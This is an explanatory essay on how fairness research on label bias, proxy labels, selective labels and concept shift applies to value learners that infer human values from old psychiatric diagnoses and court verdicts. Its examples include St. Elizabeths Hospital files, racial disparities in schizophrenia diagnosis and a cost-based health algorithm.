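# Historical decisions as biased labels: what fairness research teaches about inferring values from old diagnoses and verdicts

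## Old diagnoses and verdicts as evidence of human values

Machine learning systems can learn from records of past decisions by hospitals, courts and employers to make similar decisions. Some researchers propose also using these records to teach systems what people value. But the records include many diagnoses and verdicts that people now reject. Fairness research, the branch of machine learning that studies unequal treatment by automated systems, has developed ways to correct training data from biased decision-makers. Most of that work concerns facts, such as whether a borrower would have repaid a loan. Learning values is a different problem, and it is not obvious which of these corrections would work for it.

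One example comes from the papers of Benjamin Karpman, a psychiatrist at St. Elizabeths Hospital, the federal asylum in Washington, D.C., from 1922 to 1961. Francis and Felts (2018), in *Diagnosis*, describe the file of a man whom police arrested for masturbating in a cinema. A court sentenced him to time at St. Elizabeths, where the diagnosis was "Homosexuality", "Narcissism". The file identifies him by a code instead of a name, and Francis and Felts give no date for it. According to MinnPost (2017), someone threw 21 boxes of Karpman's records into a trash bin outside the hospital, and an anonymous finder sent them to the University of Minnesota.

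Verdict and diagnosis are hard to separate in such a file, and the law of the District of Columbia formally joined them in 1948. Under that year's Sexual Psychopath Act, a court appointed two psychiatrists to examine the person and report in writing whether he was a "sexual psychopath". If the court found that he was, it had to commit him to St. Elizabeths, where he stayed until the hospital's superintendent judged that he had recovered enough not to be dangerous.

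If a developer gives a learning system the cinema file and thousands like it, the system might infer that the man was ill, that homosexuality is an illness, or only that psychiatrists at one hospital thought so. The right inference depends on what the recorded diagnosis is evidence of.

### How a system learns from records

The most common way to learn from records is supervised learning. A developer collects cases and describes each one by its features, such as the person's age, the reason for the arrest, or the symptoms a doctor noted. Each case also has a label, which here is the recorded diagnosis or verdict. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then runs the model on new cases.

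In a hypothetical archive, 1,000 files mention a same-sex relationship, and 900 of those carry a diagnosis of mental disorder. A model that uses only this feature fits the archive best by giving a new file that mentions such a relationship a 0.9 probability of the diagnosis, whether or not the 900 diagnoses were correct.

Developers usually want to predict the target, which is what the label is supposed to record, such as actual illness, guilt or wrongness. Training estimates P(label | features), the probability that someone with these features received the label. This equals P(target | features) if the labels are true, and developers usually assume that they are. The ordinary test of a model does not check this assumption. Developers measure how well the model predicts the labels in data held back from training, but those files come from the same archive and the same doctors, so the model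 scores well for reproducing the doctors' errors.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging facts, judging norms* that developers have already trained decision systems using historical judgments as labels, though nobody collected them for that purpose. Fairness researchers call it label bias when errors in such labels differ in rate or direction between groups of people.

### Why value learners draw on official records

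A value learner is a system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, judgments and records. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats a value as a psychological fact, represented by an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. Much of the research tries to recover these numbers from behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit different values, and more behavioural data alone can't solve this problem. In De Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

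Another way to learn human values is to ask people for their judgments and use the answers as labels. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) did this, treating value learning as a problem for supervised and self-supervised deep learning. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) combined five large collections of such answers for Delphi, a system that passes moral judgment on everyday situations. The paper states that the combined data represent the values of the crowdworkers who supplied them.

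Crowdworkers judge imaginary cases quickly, and their answers don't send anyone to prison or hospital. Official records look like better evidence of human values because they are numerous and concern real people, and because a judge or doctor has signed them and may have to answer for them. *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that surveys and crowd labels lack an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences, whereas law produces resolutions that anyone can verify and expresses values with democratic endorsement. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) adds that ordinary human feedback suffers from cognitive limitations and biases. It proposes taking the training signal from the legal judgments in court opinions, which it describes as numerous and high-quality. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the role of precedent for a judge to that of training data for a model.

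These arguments are strongest for law that is still in force. *Law Informs Code* describes public law as an up-to-date source, which an archive is not. The Sexual Psychopath Act met most of the argument's criteria. Congress passed it (though the District's residents had no vote there), courts applied it, and qualified experts signed the reports. The parallel with precedent is also incomplete, because lawyers stop citing a decision once a court overrules it, while a training set has no such procedure unless somebody builds one.

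### Finding of fact and application of a standard

A diagnosis or verdict combines a finding of fact, that a person did something or has some trait, with a standard for judging that fact, such as a diagnostic criterion or a criminal statute. In the cinema file, the facts are that the man masturbated in public and, the psychiatrist concluded, that he desired men. Several standards turned these facts into labels, and only some of those standards survive in any form. Public masturbation is still an offence in most places. The current psychiatric manual includes a diagnosis descended from "narcissism", but none descended from homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove in 1973.

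Gambino (2010), in *Mental Health and Ideals of Citizenship*, found that doctors at St. Elizabeths considered same-sex desire a sign of deep psychological maladjustment but protested against laws that made consensual sex between adults a crime. Given the same finding of fact, they applied a medical standard and rejected a criminal one, which shows how separate a finding can be from the standard applied to it.

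In practice the parts are less independent than this suggests. Balagopalan and colleagues invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Online workers labeled 2,000 images or texts per rule, with 20 workers per item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, the workers did not see the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if any of the three was. In the normative condition, the workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

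Under all four rules, the workers who judged violations found fewer of them, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The gap was under 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and pets. These workers also reported 11 of the 12 underlying features less often. Telling the factual group about the setting did not remove the gap. Models trained on the factual labels judged more harshly than people did, and lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 per cent of their training labels had been corrupted. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) describes a benchmark for language models that uses a related distinction, pairing a descriptive question with a normative one in each of 697 scenarios.

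Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to take the facts from an old verdict and apply a modern standard to them, because the psychiatrist who recorded those facts knew the standard of the time and what would follow. Online workers judging a school lunch were lenient, but a doctor who thought homosexuality dangerous may well have been harsher.

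### Four readings of a rejected label

There are four possible explanations for an old diagnosis or verdict that now looks wrong. The decision-maker may have got the facts wrong, applied the standard to some people and not to others, or correctly applied a standard that people have since rejected. Or the label may accurately record what people valued at the time.

If the facts are wrong, the remedy is better evidence. A psychiatrist who infers a lasting orientation from one arrest in a cinema could easily be mistaken, and Karpman made such mistakes. In 1958 he wrote to the commanding officer of the Army Map Service to certify that the astronomer Frank Kameny was not homosexual. Kameny was, and after losing his job he founded the Mattachine Society of Washington, a gay rights organisation. A developer who learns this can correct Karpman's finding, but in a data set that still counts homosexuality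 as a disorder, the correction moves Kameny from the healthy group to the ill group. The record becomes more accurate, but it also reinforces the old standard slightly in the value learner.

Measuring whether a law was applied unequally requires comparing people who did the same thing. Francis and Felts report 96 indictments in the first year of the Sexual Psychopath Act, nearly half of them for sodomy, and three commitments to St. Elizabeths. They also write that the Act gave police the tools to raid and entrap the city's gay community. Francis and Felts are campaigners who went looking for evidence of persecution, which does not make their findings wrong. But without a comparison group, their figures suggest selective enforcement and cannot measure it.

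Suppose the comparison existed. Police arrest 200 men for the same act in the same cinemas and take 100 of them to be homosexual. Courts send 60 of those 100 to hospital, but only 10 of the other 100. A developer can now give the cinema file less weight in training, or change its label, until the two rates are equal. But the rates would be equal with 10 men committed from each group or with 60, so equality alone doesn't determine what the rate should be.

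This remedy suits the decision to commit the man better than it suits his diagnosis. A standard that classes homosexuality as an illness singles out one group by definition. A hospital can apply it to every homosexual patient and no one else, and an audit for inconsistent application will find no inconsistency.

The objection in that case is to the standard. The diagnosis was correct by the rule then in use, so more evidence about the man or more even-handed doctors would not help. Researchers who study changing data call it concept shift when the same case comes to receive a different label. A developer might keep the finding that the man desired men and replace "disorder" with "no disorder", drop the diagnosis from training, or date it so that the system does not treat it as a current judgment. Replacing the label makes the archive given to a value learner agree with present judgments,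 whereas dating the diagnosis preserves the information that people changed their minds.

Someone who reads the file as a report of past values will keep the label but take it to mean "psychiatrists at St. Elizabeths classed this man as ill" rather than "this man was ill". Some systems already treat old text this way. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a language model that they tried to train only on English works from before 1931, including scientific journals and case law, and they warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth claim that models with a fixed cutoff date reproduce the normative judgments of their period more reliably than a modern model instructed to role-play, though their post gives no measurements.

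People readily treat the output of such a model as evidence of what people once believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or a current model on matters such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted talkie's verdicts, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted the current model's. Yet Yakura and colleagues warn that the experiment does not establish what people of the period believed, because the model extends a written record that is partial and unevenly preserved.

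The Karpman files have the same weakness. Most encounters between psychiatrists and queer patients left no trace, according to History Workshop's *In the Shadow of Diagnosis*, a piece on the historian Regina Kunzel's book about the files. The people being diagnosed also did not necessarily share the psychiatrists' standard. The activist Barbara Gittings, quoted in Wilcox Archives' *Diagnosis*, remembered that others could dismiss anything gay people said on their own behalf as their sickness talking. A diagnosis field therefore records the psychiatrists' values, and a developer who labels it "what Americans valued in the 1950s" replaces the old error with a new one.

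Even the psychiatrists' values are hard to infer from their diagnoses. Karpman wrote that homosexuality carried a danger of corrupting other people and disturbing their normal sexual development. If he believed that, his diagnoses may express a wish to protect the young, combined with a false belief about what threatened them. They may equally express plain aversion, and the label would be the same. Ben's can of anchovies has the same ambiguity. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the harder question of whether, when a value rests on a false belief, a system should go by what the person wanted or by what he would have wanted had he known better.

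More than one reading of the same file could be right, and the file alone isn't enough to tell which. Somebody has to choose, and the choice affects what a system later infers about people's values. When may someone change an old label or give it less weight, and who is entitled to decide?

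## Label bias, noise, proxies and missing outcomes

Whether to correct an old label depends on what is wrong with it. Fairness researchers distinguish four faults in training data: label bias, label noise, proxy labels and selective labels. Label noise is error that affects every group of people alike. A proxy label records something other than the target, such as the cost of a patient's treatment instead of how ill the patient is. Selective labels leave gaps in the record because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed. Collecting more data makes noise mostly harmless but does not fix the other three faults.

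### Label noise and label bias

Write Y* for the target, which nobody observes directly, Y for the recorded label, and G for the person's group. Y* and Y are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. For any group g, two flip rates describe how often the record is wrong:

α_g = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g)

β_g = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, G = g)

If the target is an illness, α is the share of healthy people whom doctors diagnose with it, and β is the share of ill people whom they miss. The errors are label noise if α and β are the same in every group, and label bias if either differs.

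A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its doctors diagnose every ill person, so β is zero, but they also diagnose some healthy people. The table shows three possible situations.

| Situation | Ill people in A | Ill people in B | Share of healthy people diagnosed in A | Share of healthy people diagnosed in B | Diagnoses on record in A | Diagnoses on record in B |
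|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 190 | 190 |
| Biased doctors | 100 | 100 | 10% | 20% | 190 | 280 |
| Real difference | 100 | 200 | 10% | 10% | 190 | 280 |

Noise can average out in a model's predictions. Suppose a patient's symptoms determine whether the patient is ill, and a model gives each patient the most common diagnosis among people with the same symptoms. If the data contain only one healthy person with a given set of symptoms, the model has a 10 per cent chance of getting that set wrong. With three such people the chance is 2.8 per cent, and with eleven it is about 0.03 per cent. But doctors still wrongly diagnose 90 of every 900 healthy people, so the totals don't improve. This excess is the same in both groups, so noise can't make two equally ill groups look different. It does shrink a real difference, which appears in the records multiplied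 by 1 − α − β. If group B has 100 more ill people, the hospital records only 90 more diagnoses.

Label bias can make equally ill groups look different. The biased doctors record 90 more diagnoses in group B, and the ratio of diagnoses between the groups would be the same if the hospital saw a million people. A model trained on their records gives a healthy person in group B twice the probability of a diagnosis that it gives a healthy person in group A. More data can make the model worse. Suppose doctors diagnose 60 per cent of the healthy people in group B who show a particular symptom. The most common label among three of these people is wrong with a probability of 65 per cent, which rises to 75 per cent for eleven people and nearly 100 per cent for several hundred.

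### Proxy labels

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Hospitals don't record need, so the developers of one widely used algorithm had it predict each patient's health care costs instead. SCAN Health Plan's slide deck *Dissecting algorithmic bias* reports that the algorithm reaches 70 million patients a year.

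Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Among patients with the same risk score, who should have been about equally ill, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers traced the difference to the algorithm's use of cost. Black patients have less access to care, and the health system spends less on them. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

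The algorithm was good at predicting cost, the task its developers had set. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would each cost $6,000 a year. A model that predicts $6,000 for each patient is exactly right about cost, and training on more data would only bring a model's predictions closer to that figure.

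Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a general condition. A proxy that results from the target is unbiased if, once the target is known, the person's group adds no information about the proxy:

P(Y | Y*, G) = P(Y | Y*)

For a yes-or-no label, this condition holds exactly when α and β are equal across groups, so proxy labels and label bias overlap. Cost fails the condition, but even a proxy that meets it can be a poor choice. If cost's only flaw were that it missed painful illnesses that are cheap to treat, the algorithm would overlook patients with those illnesses whatever their race, and comparing groups would not reveal the problem.

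A developer who tests a model against a biased proxy will not see the bias. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that efforts to make the model fairer by that test, such as fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness with respect to the target. A second measure of the same target can reveal the bias. If people with equal scores differ by group on an unbiased measure, they also differ on the target. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the groups are the same on the target, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

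Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the fault because they had measures of illness that did not depend on cost. One was the number of active chronic conditions, according to Mhasawade and colleagues. That number has a weakness, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But this would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so it can't explain why they looked sicker. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

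*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a predictive system into two steps. The developer first adopts a measurement model, a rule for estimating the target Y* from the available data, and then trains a prediction model to reproduce that estimate for new people. A developer who uses cost as the label has adopted the measurement model "need equals cost", even if they never wrote it down. The usual test on held-back data checks only the prediction step. Developers can't learn the measurement model from past records, because the records don't contain Y*, so they have to base it on assumptions.

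Guerdan and colleagues recommend several ways to check those assumptions. One is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others that experts also connect with the target. A child welfare agency, for instance, may have records of substantiated abuse, repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital stays. Statisticians can also estimate the error rates of several diagnostic tests from their pattern of agreement, without knowing who is ill. The simplest methods assume that, among people with the same true condition, an error by one test doesn't make an error by another more likely. That is plausible for two unrelated laboratory tests, but much less so for two psychiatrists who trained together and read each other's notes.

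### Selective labels

In the cost example, every patient had a label, though it was the wrong one. Guerdan and colleagues also draw a causal diagram for cases in which a past decision affects the labels themselves. In the diagram, the decision-maker relies on the written record, X, and on things the record leaves out, Z. The decision, D, can then affect both the target and its proxy. Besides ordinary measurement error, this arrangement can produce four further biases, which Guerdan and colleagues call intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding.

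Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and wants to know whether that person would commit a crime if released. Past cases answer this only for the people whom judges released. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the difficulty in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with it in 2018 when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. If Y* is 1 for someone who would reoffend on release, and D is 1 for someone whom the judge did release, the records can give

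P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1)

while the judge needs P(Y* = 1 | X). The two are equal only if, among defendants with the same record, release has nothing to do with the risk of reoffending. But judges try to release the safer ones, and they see things in court that no file contains.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 50 who seem steadiest, and 10 of them reoffend. Of the 50 in jail, 20 would have reoffended if released. The true rate is 30 per cent, but the recorded rate among those released is 20 per cent, and it would stay at about 20 per cent if the same judge saw ten thousand more such defendants. If judges are stricter with one group than with another, the error will differ between the groups. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models predicting re-arrest work less well for groups that judges have often denied bail.

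Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others. If courts assign cases roughly at random, the people released by a lenient judge include some whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes help fill in some of the missing outcomes for similar defendants whom strict judges did jail. The method fails for any kind of defendant whom even the most lenient judge jails, because there is no record of what such people do when released.

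Bail data usually contain more than one fault. Courts know about re-arrests, a proxy for reoffending that depends partly on where the police patrol. A decision can also change the outcome. When a social worker places a family in a programme that prevents harm, the family enters the data as low-risk. A model trained on such data underestimates the danger to similar families who get no help.

The files from St. Elizabeths have similar gaps. A committed man's file can't show what he would have done if the court had let him go. Men who avoided both the police and the psychiatrists have no file at all, and a larger archive from the same hospital would contain more committed men but still none of these men.

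### Schizophrenia diagnoses in the United States

Clinicians in the United States diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people than in white people, and they have no laboratory test to check which diagnoses are right. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) combined 55 studies in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for white people (95 per cent confidence interval 1.59 to 3.66).

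Odds are the number of people with a diagnosis divided by the number without it, so an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of rates when the diagnosis is common. If 20 per cent of a clinic's white patients had the diagnosis, odds 2.42 times as high would mean that about 38 per cent of its Black patients had it, not 48 per cent. Newspapers tend to ignore this distinction. New York Amsterdam News (2025) writes that Black patients are "2.4 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis. It also reports its own count from New York City hospitals, where people discharged with a psychotic disorder were nearly three times as likely to be Black as white. It cites an expert who considers clinician bias the likely root cause.

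A hospital count can't establish whether clinicians misjudged Black patients, because the figures would be the same if more Black people were ill or if equally ill white people more often stayed out of hospital.

If loose clinical impressions cause the gap, a fixed list of questions should narrow it. Olbert and colleagues found that the odds were 1.77 times as high for Black people in the 14 studies that used structured interviews, and 2.43 times as high in the 41 that did not. The difference was not statistically significant, though they think structured interviews may have a small effect. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against clinician bias, because a structured interviewer still sees the patient and decides whether an answer counts as a delusion. Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues (2023), in *The weaponization of medicine*, argue that clinicians who feel less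 empathy for Black patients read sadness as anger and fear as paranoia. If so, bias may affect how clinicians interpret a patient before they record any answers.

Studies that hide the patient's race test for bias more directly. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) summarises several. In one, Strakowski and colleagues studied 79 patients whom experts agreed had mood disorders. Interviewers who met the patients were more likely to diagnose a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder than experts who read transcripts of the same interviews with all racial cues removed. The interviewers also noted more psychotic symptoms in Black patients than in white patients, but the experts did not. A later study of 610 patients at six sites found no racial difference in blinded ratings of depression and mania, but higher ratings of hallucinations and delusions for Black patients.

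These results suggest that clinicians overlook depression and mania in Black patients and give too much weight to psychotic symptoms. Since doctors should rule out mood disorders before they diagnose schizophrenia, this would lead to false schizophrenia diagnoses. *A Naturalistic Study* looked for such misdiagnoses in outpatient records from New Jersey. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients and 2 of 80 white patients screened positive for fairly severe depression. The difference is large, but it rests on ten people, and perhaps a third to a half of people who score that high on the questionnaire don't have major depression.

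Bazargan-Hejazi, Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits*, found a similar pattern in 1,155 visits to doctors' offices for psychotic disorders. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 1.94 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis but only 0.42 times the odds of schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. This difference could arise because doctors missed mood symptoms in Black patients or because those patients had fewer of them, and Bazargan-Hejazi and colleagues leave the cause open.

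The main evidence for a real difference comes from van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*. In their meta-analysis, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.07 times as high for Black people. They also examined surveys that ask ordinary people about hallucinations and similar experiences, where the answers don't depend on a clinician's diagnosis. In one set of surveys of 16,423 people, 15.3 per cent of Black people and 9.7 per cent of white people reported such experiences. Van der Ven and colleagues conclude that diagnostic bias alone does not explain the gap, and they propose that discrimination, trauma and poor neighbourhoods make some Black people ill.

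The overall size of the difference in reported experiences is less clear. The abstract gives 0.10 standard deviations, but the results table gives 0.23 and lists 0.10 for a comparison between Black and Asian people, so the abstract is probably mistaken. The questionnaires may also be biased proxies. On one of them, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis rated themselves at least as severely as people who were.

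Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, tried to measure the bias itself. They took the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large medical center and had a language model, instructed to read as the patient would, label every sentence as negative, neutral or positive. They used the share of negative sentences as their measure of the patient's exposure to bias.

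In the raw counts reported by Valentine and colleagues, Black patients had about 2.1 times white patients' odds of a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. The reported odds ratio was 1.10 after adjustment for age, sex, local income and medical history. When they added the share of negative sentences to the model, the coefficient for Black patients was no longer significant. They read this as a sign that exposure to bias accounts for part of what race had seemed to predict.

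That reading depends on negative sentences being a good proxy for bias, but even a fair-minded doctor will write a more negative note about a patient with severe symptoms. Valentine and colleagues reply that the language model refused to label the most explicit sentences, so the worst symptoms may be missing from the data. But the language model failed to label fewer than 1 per cent of sentences for any reason, which is too few to make much difference. Black patients had a higher share of negative sentences because their notes were shorter, not because they had a larger number of negative sentences. Because the effect of negative language could vary by race in the statistical model, the coefficient for Black patients describes the gap at only one level of negativity, not overall.

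The race-blind studies are the best evidence here that clinicians treat Black patients differently, because they hold the interview constant. They show that some of the disparity is label bias, but not how much, because they did not include people who never reached a psychiatrist, and experts had already judged that none of the 79 patients in the first study had schizophrenia.

### Two assumptions about unequal records

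A disparity in labels does prove something. It shows that the groups differ in how often they have the condition, in how often the record is wrong, or in who gets into the record at all. It can't divide the gap among these causes. Leaving aside missing people, and writing π_g for the base rate of group g, the share of the group with a positive label is

P(Y = 1 | G = g) = (1 − β_g)π_g + α_g(1 − π_g)

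With two groups, the records give two shares, but the right-hand sides contain six unknowns. Equal shares would not prove that the records are fair, because a real difference between the groups and a bias in the opposite direction can cancel out.

To interpret the records, an analyst has to assume something about the people they describe. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), named two such assumptions, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal". Under the first, differences in the data reflect real differences between people. Under the second, the groups are alike in the quality that matters, and any difference in the data comes from how someone observed or recorded it.

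In the hypothetical hospital with 190 diagnoses in group A and 280 in group B, someone who takes the gap at face value concludes that group B has more ill people, while someone who assumes the groups have equal rates of illness concludes that the doctors are biased. The records are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two. For example, group B could have 150 ill people while its doctors wrongly diagnose about 15 per cent of the healthy ones. The evidence on schizophrenia suggests a mixture, since there are signs of both biased judgment and a real difference in symptoms.

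"Equal" is also ambiguous, because two groups could have equal rates of illness in a just society without having them now. Van der Ven and colleagues don't think that Black people are naturally more prone to psychosis. But if racism makes more of them ill, a developer who forced the diagnosis rates to match would delete true diagnoses from the record. Even so, some of the correction algorithms that fairness researchers use assume equal base rates.

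Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against the patients' illnesses, so they did not have to choose an assumption. It is hard to say what a value learner could check an old diagnosis against. Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the Oracle Test, which supposes that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. If the proxy is cost, the remaining concern is whether costly patients are the sick ones, which a researcher can check. If the model perfectly predicts which patients the St. Elizabeths psychiatrists would have diagnosed with homosexuality, the remaining concern is whether homosexuality is an illness, and more facts about the patients will not settle that.

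Agreement among experts can't replace a missing outcome. Guerdan and colleagues list a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that takes the experts' decision as the true label when experts decide consistently. The method may work well for screening reports of child abuse. Applied to the St. Elizabeths files, it would treat the diagnosis of homosexuality as especially reliable, because the psychiatrists agreed about it.

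Checking labels against a perfect outside measure of the facts can still miss an error in them. Faber and colleagues recall Samuel Cartwright, a physician who taught at the University of Louisiana and described "drapetomania", a disease that supposedly caused enslaved people to run away. A developer could check each of these diagnoses against whether the person ran away, and might find that every one matched. The diagnoses would still be wrong, because wanting to escape from slavery is not a disease. A developer who wants a value learner to reject them has to take that judgment from somewhere other than Cartwright's records, and explain why that source deserves more trust than he does.

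## Biased judges, changed facts and changed standards

In an archive that covers decades, a diagnosis can become rarer because people got healthier, doctors made fewer mistakes, or doctors stopped counting the condition as an illness. The old and new records differ in all three cases, but a developer who trains a model on the old records should treat those records differently in each case.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

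Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer trains a model and the data that the model later has to judge. If X stands for the features of a case and Y for its label, the probability of each combination of features and label splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

The three main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

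In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features has the same chance of the label as before:

P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X), while P_old(Y | X) = P_new(Y | X)

Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older people. More of its patients now have heart disease, but a 70-year-old with chest pain is as likely to have it as before. Diagnoses rise even though neither the disease nor the way doctors diagnose it has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definitions of dataset shift don't specify whether such side effects occur, and that researchers often don't discuss them.

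In label shift, the label becomes more or less common, but cases with a given label look the same as before:

P_old(Y) ≠ P_new(Y), while P_old(X | Y) = P_new(X | Y)

Influenza is more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. A patient with a fever is therefore more likely to have influenza in winter than in summer, so P(Y | X) changes too. A model trained on summer patients will underestimate the winter risk. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the model's output with Bayes' theorem. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes the procedure.

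In concept shift, the same case comes to receive a different label:

P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X)

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives an example from Thailand. A woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 version of the statute does list them, so the same facts would now lead to the opposite decision.

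Concept shift is the hardest of the three to correct. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), researchers have studied covariate shift and label shift a good deal because one factor stays fixed in each, which makes the mathematics manageable. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as an unknown change in the relationship between X and Y.

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) contrasts medicine, where the disease determines the symptoms, with lending, where a customer's behaviour determines whether the lender classes the customer as good or bad. When an illness spreads, we have reason to expect its symptoms to stay the same. A verdict is more like a credit rating, since the facts and the statute together determine it. An old psychiatric diagnosis could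 fit either pattern. If the psychiatrists at St. Elizabeths were only applying a criterion to a man's desires, no underlying disease would keep the diagnosed men alike once the criterion changed.

An analyst may not be able to identify the kind of shift from data alone. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) covers estimating how common a label is in new, unlabeled data. Under its assumptions, an analyst cannot tell covariate shift from label shift by looking at the data.

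### Three histories of the same decline

Suppose examiners in 1950 gave a label to 300 of every 1,000 people, and examiners in 2000 gave it to 100. At least three things could explain the drop.

The condition may have become rarer, falling from 300 people to 100, with every label correct. Or 100 people had it in both years, and the examiners of 1950 also mislabeled two ninths of the other 900:

100 + (2/9 × 900) = 100 + 200 = 300

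Or 300 people had the same trait in both years. Examiners in 1950 labeled all of them, but by 2000 the standard had narrowed, perhaps by requiring that the trait also cause the person distress, and only a third still qualified:

1/3 × 300 = 100

| History | People with the condition or trait in 1950 | People with it in 2000 | Labels that were mistakes by the standard of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer condition | 300 | 100 | 0 |
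| Mislabeling | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Narrower standard | 300 | 300 | 0 |

If the condition became rarer, the labels from 1950 are all correct and a developer should keep them. Only their proportions are out of date. Weighting each positive record by 10/30, or 1/3, and each negative record by 90/70, or 9/7, makes the archive match the base rate of 2000, since 300 × 1/3 = 100 and 700 × 9/7 = 900. Suppose a model trained on the unweighted archive gives a new patient even odds of having the condition. The corrected odds are 1/3 to 9/7, or 7 to 27, a probability of about 21 per cent.

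If the examiners mislabeled people, a positive label from 1950 is correct only one time in three, while every negative label is correct. The developer has to find the 200 false labels or allow for them. Take 100 people with the new patient's features, 50 of whom would have received the label in 1950, and let p be the number who truly have the condition. Then

p + 2/9 × (100 − p) = 50

and p is about 36, so the same patient has a 36 per cent chance of the condition. This calculation assumes that the examiners were equally likely to mislabel any healthy person. Biased examiners would not be, and the developer would need a separate error rate for each group.

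If the standard narrowed, the examiners of 1950 made no mistakes by the rule they were using, and the developer should keep each label with its date. To learn what label a person would have received in 2000, someone has to check the 300 positive files for signs of distress. The 700 negative files don't need checking, because anyone who did not meet the broader standard would not meet the narrower one either. The new patient's chance of receiving the modern label is between zero and 50 per cent, depending on how likely that patient is to be distressed. If the examiners of 1950 never recorded whether people were distressed, no one can determine the modern labels from their files.

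A developer who picks the wrong history may not notice, because weights of 1/3 and 9/7 bring the archive to 10 per cent positive under all three histories. But if the examiners mislabeled people, two thirds of the remaining positive weight belongs to people who never had the condition. If the standard narrowed, two thirds belongs to people who have the trait but do not meet the modern standard.

The features can help to test whether the condition became rarer, provided that doctors still notice and write down the same things. If it did become rarer, fewer people in 2000 should have its symptoms. If the labels changed because of mislabeling or a narrower standard, the features should have the same distribution in 1950 and 2000, and only the labels should differ. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) lists this as one form of concept shift. The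 features can't distinguish mislabeling from a narrower standard unless the files contain everything the examiners saw, in which case identical files with different labels would point to mistakes.

### Evidence that could separate the histories

The most direct test is for reviewers to re-read the 300 positive files from 1950 and judge each one by the standard of 1950 and then by the standard of 2000. If the files are complete and accurate, the pair of results should differ depending on whether the judges were biased, the facts changed or the standards changed.

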